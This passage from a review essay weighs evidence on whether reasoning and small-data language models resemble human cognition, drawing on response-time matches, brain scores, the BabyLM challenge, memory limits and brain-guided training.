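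The experiment supports the view that the match comes from being rewarded for solving problems. But developers usually train smaller models on the traces to save money, so the students' smaller size may explain part of the weaker match. Davidson (2025) also points out in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* that many reasoning models learn from both worked examples and reinforcement, which makes it hard to tell which one produces the match.

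### Problems whose difficulty doesn't show

A model might also learn which problems look hard. "Some A are not B" signals a difficult syllogism, and a model could write more whenever that form appears. Arthur therefore chose abductive reasoning, finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Either Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the form of the sentences doesn't indicate which explanation is better or how hard the choice is.

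In Arthur's experiment, 120 people each answered 40 of 160 such items. Long items take longer to read, and the correlation between length and response time was 0.67, so Arthur removed the effect of length with a partial correlation:

partial *r* = (*r*(trace, time) − *r*(trace, length) × *r*(time, length)) / √[(1 − *r*(trace, length)²) × (1 − *r*(time, length)²)]

Suppose trace length correlates at 0.55 with response time and 0.5 with item length. The formula gives (0.55 − 0.5 × 0.67) / √(0.75 × 0.55), or about 0.33, so much of the apparent match would come from longer items taking longer to read. The table shows the actual partial correlations. For three models, Arthur also averaged the trace lengths from 10 or 25 runs in which the model picked its tokens partly at random.

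| Model | Parameters | One run | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 0.26 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.55 | not tested |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 0.36 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1 trillion | 0.30 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 671 billion | 0.20 | not tested |

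Arthur concludes that size did not predict the match, which is clearly right across developers. Within both families that have two sizes, though, the larger model did better. But the last column shows that averaging GPT-OSS-20B's runs raised it to the level of a single run of GPT-OSS-120B, so the smaller model's disadvantage may have been partly noise in its traces. To find out, researchers would have to average the larger model's runs too.

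The difference between R1 and V3 was in the same direction as on ARC, but here it was not statistically significant. Reinforcement learning is therefore a plausible source of the match, but not a well-established one.

People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People chose the right explanation 82.5% of the time on items that R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning and had not memorised the answers. But when people do slightly worse than chance on two-choice questions, the official answers may be doubtful, and a sensible reader would then choose the same "wrong" answers as the model.

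### Judgements without a right answer

Davidson used a task with no right answer. In the experiment, 1,854 people saw pairs of invented social media posts and picked the one that more clearly broke a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs. The choice is easy when only one post contains a serious slur, but when both contain the same slur, the reader has to weigh other things, such as the topic and the replies. People took 31% longer over pairs with the same slur, and the models' reasoning traces were between 51% and 306% longer.

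Davidson set the difficulty in advance and kept the posts similar in length, so input length can't explain this result. Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation too. Davidson accepts that models may have learned a general habit of writing more about close comparisons.

For single decisions, the correlation between response time and trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions by the combination of slurs in the two posts, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Much of this jump is what one would expect from averaging away noise:

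observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of times × reliability of traces)

Reliability is the share of variation that would recur if the measurement were repeated. If the true correlation is 0.9, but a single response time has a reliability of 0.05 and a single trace has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.04 = 0.18. Averaging also hides any differences between people and models within each group of posts. The high figure therefore shows that people and models respond to the same broad feature, which was the purpose of the experiment, but not that they find the same individual posts difficult.

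Not every model follows the human pattern. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapted a test in which people are slower to process pairings that go against common associations. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens on such pairings, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer on them in the tests about race and gender. Different post-training is one possible reason.

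### When to give up

These correlations all compare different problems. Wang reanalysed the data from three of de Varda and colleagues' tasks to compare attempts at the same problem. On ARC, people who solved a given problem had spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed, whereas models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. People and models both took longer on harder problems overall, so a correlation across problems would not have revealed this difference.

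Records of people's actions on the grids suggest one reason. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. Some people evidently gave up early, while others worked hard and still failed. The models' failed traces on ARC contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of similar length, as though the models kept reconsidering without making progress.

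The intuitive task showed effects in the same directions, although the human effect was not statistically reliable. Relational reasoning showed a different pattern, with successful attempts longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. However, each model made only five to eight errors, too few to support a firm conclusion. The human ARC records don't identify individuals, so the longer successful attempts may come from conscientious people who are both slower and more accurate. Wang had only one attempt per problem from each model, so the comparison is between different models rather than repeated attempts by the same model.

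Wang explains the contrast by applying the trade-off between reward and computation to each further step of thinking. Another step is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement in the answer is greater than the loss from spending more time and computation. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points and another minute would raise the chance of finding it by 3 percentage points, an expected gain of 3 points. Someone who loses 5 points by spending that minute should stop, but a system that loses only 1 point should continue. People and models could follow the same rule and still behave differently, because people have more valuable uses for their time. This explanation preserves a similarity at the rational level, but only by attributing the difference in behavior to how much is lost by thinking longer, as we would expect from Griffiths's argument from human limits. Models may also overestimate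 how much another step will help. Wang proposes giving models randomly chosen token budgets to test whether the extra tokens improve their answers.

### Fitting people and models with the same variables

Trace length is a single number, so it provides limited evidence about an algorithm. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) fitted a small model of decision-making to both people and language models. The task has four buttons, and each lights up red or green when pressed. One button gives red 90% of the time and the others 50%. On each round, some buttons may be unavailable. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to pick the button that favors red.

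The fitted model has four variables. One describes memory, another how closely choices follow the evidence, a third any preference for particular buttons, and the last how well the player avoids unavailable ones. Memory works like this:

*h*(now) = (1 − β) × *h*(before) + new evidence

Here *h* is the evidence collected for a button. A player with β = 0 remembers all evidence equally well, a positive β means forgetting, and a negative β means giving early evidence more weight. A red light adds log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, to a button's total, and a green light adds log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61. If a button gives three reds and then a green, its total with perfect memory is 0.15, so it is still slightly more likely than an unpressed button. With β = 0.5, the early reds have faded and the total is −1.09, so the player rejects it.

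When models reasoned longer, most moved towards β = 0 and their final answers followed the evidence more closely. Both changes brought them nearer to skilled human players. The best model found the right button about as often as the average person, at 61%. Many of these models were run at both low and high effort with the same parameters, so the shift can't be due to size. Reasoning models also ended up closer to people than models that, like Centaur, had been further trained on human choices.

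Reasoning made the models' use of evidence more human-like, but they improved much less at choosing which button to press next. Their presses depended less on what they had already seen than people's did, and the top quarter of people were still clearly better at collecting evidence.

The variables give a more detailed comparison than accuracy does, but the problem remains that good performers resemble each other. Adding up evidence correctly here means having a β near 0, so any system that gets better at the task will move towards that value, and towards skilled people. The fitted model also assumes that every person and language model keeps a running total for each button. It describes behaviour well, but Guiomar, Torre and colleagues present the totals as hypotheses and have not yet looked for them in the language models' activations.

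### Brain activity during games

One study, *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), does compare the activations of reasoning models with human brain activity, using fMRI recordings of 32 people learning simple video games. The players saw coloured squares on a grid and had to discover by trial and error what each colour did and how to win. Eight reasoning models, the smallest with 9 billion parameters, played from text descriptions of the same grids.

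The language models needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time, while agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning needed far more. Encoding models based on the language models' activations predicted brain activity about ten times as well as those based on the agents. They also predicted it more than six times as well as those based on untrained copies of the same networks. The untrained copies have layers of the same width, so width can't be the main reason for the language models' advantage.

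However, Botos and colleagues predicted brain activity from the models' activations after giving them a record of the game without any reasoning traces. After further manipulations, they concluded that the match with brain activity came from how the models represented the state of the game, not from how they planned or reasoned about it. The match in thinking time and the match in brain activity may therefore have different sources. The study had no language models without reasoning training, so it can't show whether that training made the activations better at predicting brain activity.

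Increasing model size improved the match to human behaviour more than the match to human brain activity. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model solved 11% of the levels and the largest 55%, compared with 75% for people. After a first win, the smaller models tended to repeat their winning route exactly, including detours, whereas people took a shorter one. This tendency weakened as the models got larger. However, the best predictor of brain activity was a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest. A different model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, played most like a person.

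## Training models under human limits

Griffiths argues that limits on data, time and memory shape how people think. If so, training a model under similar limits should make it more like a person, and scaling, which loosens those limits, should make it less like one. Limits can also be too tight, since a model that had read only a thousand words would have less to learn from than any child and would hardly resemble one. Models should therefore be most human-like when their data and memory are about as limited as a person's.

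### A child's share of words

Children hear perhaps 3 to 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by age ten, according to one estimate cited in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024). Other estimates of the total by age ten go as low as 9 million. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion tokens.

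*Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this gap matters to linguists. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out the grammar of their language from the evidence alone, so they must be born with some constraints on grammar. A model with no built-in grammar could show otherwise by learning the same rules from as many words as a child hears. A model that has read thousands of times more words can't show this, because it may have found evidence that no child gets. Its training text may even include linguistics textbooks that explain the rules.

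### Brain scores after 100 million words

Hosseini and colleagues trained four GPT-2-style models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They then measured each model's brain score on the same recordings Schrimpf had used, taken while people read short passages. Scores rose with the amount of data. The model trained on 100 million words did about as well as the standard GPT-2, while the models trained on 1 million and 10 million did significantly worse.

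Hosseini and colleagues conclude that as many words as a child hears may be enough. However, they trained their 100-million-word model on the same text repeatedly, which is not how children hear language, for a total of about 1.9 billion tokens. In a second experiment, they tracked a model trained on a collection of 9 billion tokens, so the text early in training was always new. After about 100 million tokens, this model's brain score was still well below its final level, and it levelled off only at around 1 billion. By the 100-million mark, the model had received only 200 parameter updates, compared with 14,250 for the other model, so it may have needed more updates rather than more words.

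The scores may also be unreliable. Hosseini and colleagues followed Schrimpf's method on the same recordings, so the problem Feghhi and colleagues found with random splits probably affects their scores too.

If the result holds, it supports only half of the prediction. Training on more words than a child hears brought little benefit, but it also did little harm, since the brain score fell only slightly between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. The peak is clearer for reading times, which the Pythia models fitted best after about 2 billion tokens. That is still about twenty times what a ten-year-old has heard. One reason may be that children also learn from what they see and do, so a model trained on the same number of words has less to learn from.

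### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, the yearly BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The organisers supply training text that includes speech to children, children's stories and film subtitles. The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "A sketch of lights does not appear" and "A sketch of lights do not appear". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

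*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the results over several years. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, got 81% of the BLiMP pairs right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people get about 90%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 challenge roughly matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Models evidently don't need trillions of words to learn much of the grammar that BLiMP covers.

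Models with the GPT-2 design did worse on rarer constructions. They scored barely above chance on forming questions, whatever text they were trained on within the 100-million-word limit. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

The models that learned best from little data didn't learn in a particularly human way. GPT-BERT trains partly by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas a listener hears only what came before. The first winner trained on its text hundreds of times. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that the models' success does not yet come from cognitively plausible mechanisms. Limiting the data rules out some ways of learning but can still leave ones that no child could use.

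In 2025 the organisers limited models to about ten passes through the data and added tests of human-likeness. These included predicting reading times and matching people's preferences about made-up words, such as whether the past tense of "veed" should be "veeded", "ved" or "vode". The table shows the average human-likeness scores of four of the organisers' own models, which all processed text from left to right during the tests. Higher scores mean a closer match with people.

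| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, mostly next-token training | 18.7 | 26.5 |
| GPT-BERT, equal mix | 16.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-BERT, mostly missing-word training | 18.9 | 23.8 |
| GPT-2 | 19.8 | 17.1 |

GPT-BERT scored higher with more data, but the versions trained on 100 million words also had about four times as many parameters. The two GPT-2 models had the same design and size, and the one trained on more data scored slightly lower. The highest score, 31.5, went to a competitor's model trained on only 10 million words. These scores therefore show no clear trend within the range of data that children get. Charpentier and colleagues also found that grammar scores rose steadily during training, but the fit to human reading times did not.

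In a paper from the same workshop, Askari and colleagues compared models with children on how well they notice when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer. Models improved with scale, but those trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. On this test, a model limited to about as many words as a child hears was less like a child than a larger model might be.

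Training models on text closer to what children hear has had mixed effects. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words did equally well on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, although in another study a child-oriented collection worked better than Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues argue that a good model of a child should benefit from the kind of input children get, so models and children must learn by different computations. This is plausible but hard to establish. No one has tested how well a child would learn from encyclopedia articles, and Bazin and colleagues note that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech directed at them.

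### Do models learn in the same order as children?

Most of the evidence on order concerns words. For the 2025 challenge, the organisers tracked each word's surprisal through training, fitted an S-shaped curve to it and used the curve to estimate when the model learned the word. They then correlated these estimates with the ages at which children learn the same words. MoEP, the model with the score of 31.5, did particularly well on this test. Its competitors had the same data limit, so the limit can't explain MoEP's closer match to children. Its mixture-of-experts design is a more likely reason. The 2026 challenge kept the test, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

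For grammar, the evidence is sparser and mostly indirect. After training on 10 million words, the model that Desai and Nair tested showed only weak signs of a mechanism for sentences with gaps. Children have heard roughly 5 to 16 million words when they first show some sensitivity to such sentences. Bazin and colleagues found that models do much of their learning in the first 10 million words and then improve mainly on constructions they already handle fairly well. On questions, GPT-2 models did about as badly after 50 million words as after 10 million. If models never master a construction, researchers can't compare where it falls in the order that models and children learn.

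Charpentier and colleagues found that models' preferences about the past tense of made-up verbs came no closer to people's for the first 10 to 50 million words of training, and then began to improve. They suggest that the models may have moved from memorising verbs, or applying rules too widely, to a real generalisation. The idea is attractive because children often say "went" first, then "goed", and later "went" again. But a flat score followed by a rise could have many causes, and the test doesn't show which verbs the models got wrong during training.

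Researchers have also tried ordering the training text like a child's input, with simple sentences first and complex ones later. This hasn't consistently helped. Choosing the next text based on the model's progress has a bigger effect, but children don't choose their input that way.

### A shorter memory

Oh and Linzen (2026) point out that language models surpass people in two kinds of memory. The models retain far more of their training text, and they have near-perfect access to the words they have just processed. Training models on less data addresses only the first.

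The simplest way to limit short-term memory is to cut off the context, so that the model predicts each word from only the last few. In 2022 Kuribayashi and others found that this made surprisal fit reading times better, according to Michaelov and Levy. They cite similar results from de Varda and Marelli (2024) and from Clark and others (2025), who used a gentler method called a recency bias. It leaves every word in the context but makes distant ones harder to retrieve. A simple version subtracts a penalty from the scores that determine how much an attention head takes from each earlier word:

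attention weights = softmax(score − *m* × distance)

Here *m* sets how quickly the model's access to earlier words fades. In the earlier example of "The keys to the cabinet", "keys" scored 2 points more than "cabinet" and supplied 88% of the attention head's information. "Keys" is three words further back, so if *m* is 0.5, it loses 1.5 points relative to "cabinet" and its share falls to 62%. The model should then make more mistakes like "The keys to the cabinet is", which people also make.

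The improved fit has two possible explanations. Readers may have lost track of the earlier words, as the limit on memory implies. Or their eyes may move on before the brain has combined the latest word with the rest of the sentence, as Michaelov and Levy propose. In that case, a model with a short context would match the timing of eye movements but not what readers remember. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same models on slower responses, such as the N400 or answers to questions about the text. A short context should improve the fit to these responses too if readers have forgotten the earlier words, but worsen it if their eyes only move early.

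A shorter memory doesn't always improve a model's fit to human reading times. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, fading memory made the model better at learning language but worsened that fit. The better learning is consistent with the argument from human limits, since a limit can push a learner towards more general rules, but the worse fit is harder to reconcile with it.

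### Training towards and away from the brain

A more direct way to make a model human-like is to train it on brain recordings. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) did this and also trained models to predict brain activity badly. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, along with fMRI scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show.

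They first gave each model an extra output that predicts the scans from the activations in its last layer. Training would normally adjust the model to make this prediction more accurate. Merlin and Toneva reversed the direction of the adjustment inside the model, so the extra output kept trying to predict the scans while the model learned to hide anything that would help it. To preserve the model's command of language, they also kept training it to predict words. The training combined the two errors:

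total loss = 0.1 × language loss + 10 × brain loss

For comparison, Merlin and Toneva put other copies through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order. Shuffled scans don't match the text, so hiding the information that predicts them has little effect on the brain score. They compared the two kinds of copies only where both kinds predicted text about equally well but differed significantly in brain score.

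Merlin and Toneva then ran more than 200 tests of linguistic knowledge. Each test measured how well a small classifier could predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. The models with lower brain scores did significantly worse overall. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2, where it just missed significance with one set of scans and was inconsistent with the other. When they averaged across models, no single area of language showed a significant loss.

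This is causal evidence that the activations that predict brain activity also carry information about grammar and meaning, but it doesn't show that the models process this information as the brain does. If the scans partly reflect whether a word is a noun or a verb, hiding whatever predicts the scans will also hide information about parts of speech. A classifier that identifies parts of speech will then do worse, however the brain or the model uses that information. The shuffled scans control for damage from the procedure but not for this loss of information. A stricter control would hide an equal amount of linguistic information that the scans don't reflect.

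Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model must match the brain to be linguistically competent, but their models predicted words about equally well with high and low brain scores. If models needed brain-like representations to predict text, as proponents of convergence suggest, those with low scores should have predicted words less well. The result is only weak evidence against convergence, because the low-scoring models may have kept the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

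Training models towards the scans had the opposite effect. These models did better than the shuffled copies in all six combinations of model and dataset, though the reversed training may have harmed the shuffled copies. They also did significantly better than the original models, a fairer comparison, in four of the six. Brain recordings therefore seem to contain something useful for language. But Merlin and Toneva imposed no human limit and didn't vary model size systematically, so they didn't test whether scaling makes models less human-like.

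### Changes inside the model

A limit can make a model's behaviour match people's more closely without making its methods more human. Shortening the context of a trained model leaves its parameters unchanged and only gives it less text to process. A recency bias changes the computation, because the penalty alters how every affected attention head combines words. But researchers add this bias by hand, and a better fit to reading times doesn't show that the rest of the model has become more human-like.

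Limiting the data probably changes what a model learns to compute. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace some of their tests with prompts, but found that the models had been trained on too little text to learn reliably from material in a prompt. They note that this ability requires induction heads, which appear only after more than 2 billion tokens. Models in the 2025 BabyLM challenge could be trained on at most 1 billion words, counting repeats, but Charpentier and colleagues did not check them for induction heads. Without these heads, a model would lack a superhuman ability to retrieve exact wording, which fits the prediction. It would also be less human in another way, because people learn from examples they have just seen.

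For grammar, limiting the data seems to have changed the mechanism less. Desai and Nair found a partly shared mechanism for sentences with gaps after 100 million words of training. It resembles the one in Pythia models, which were trained on roughly 2,000 times as much text. The studies used different sentences, so the comparison is loose. But if more data drove models away from human ways of handling grammar, the two mechanisms should have differed more than they did.
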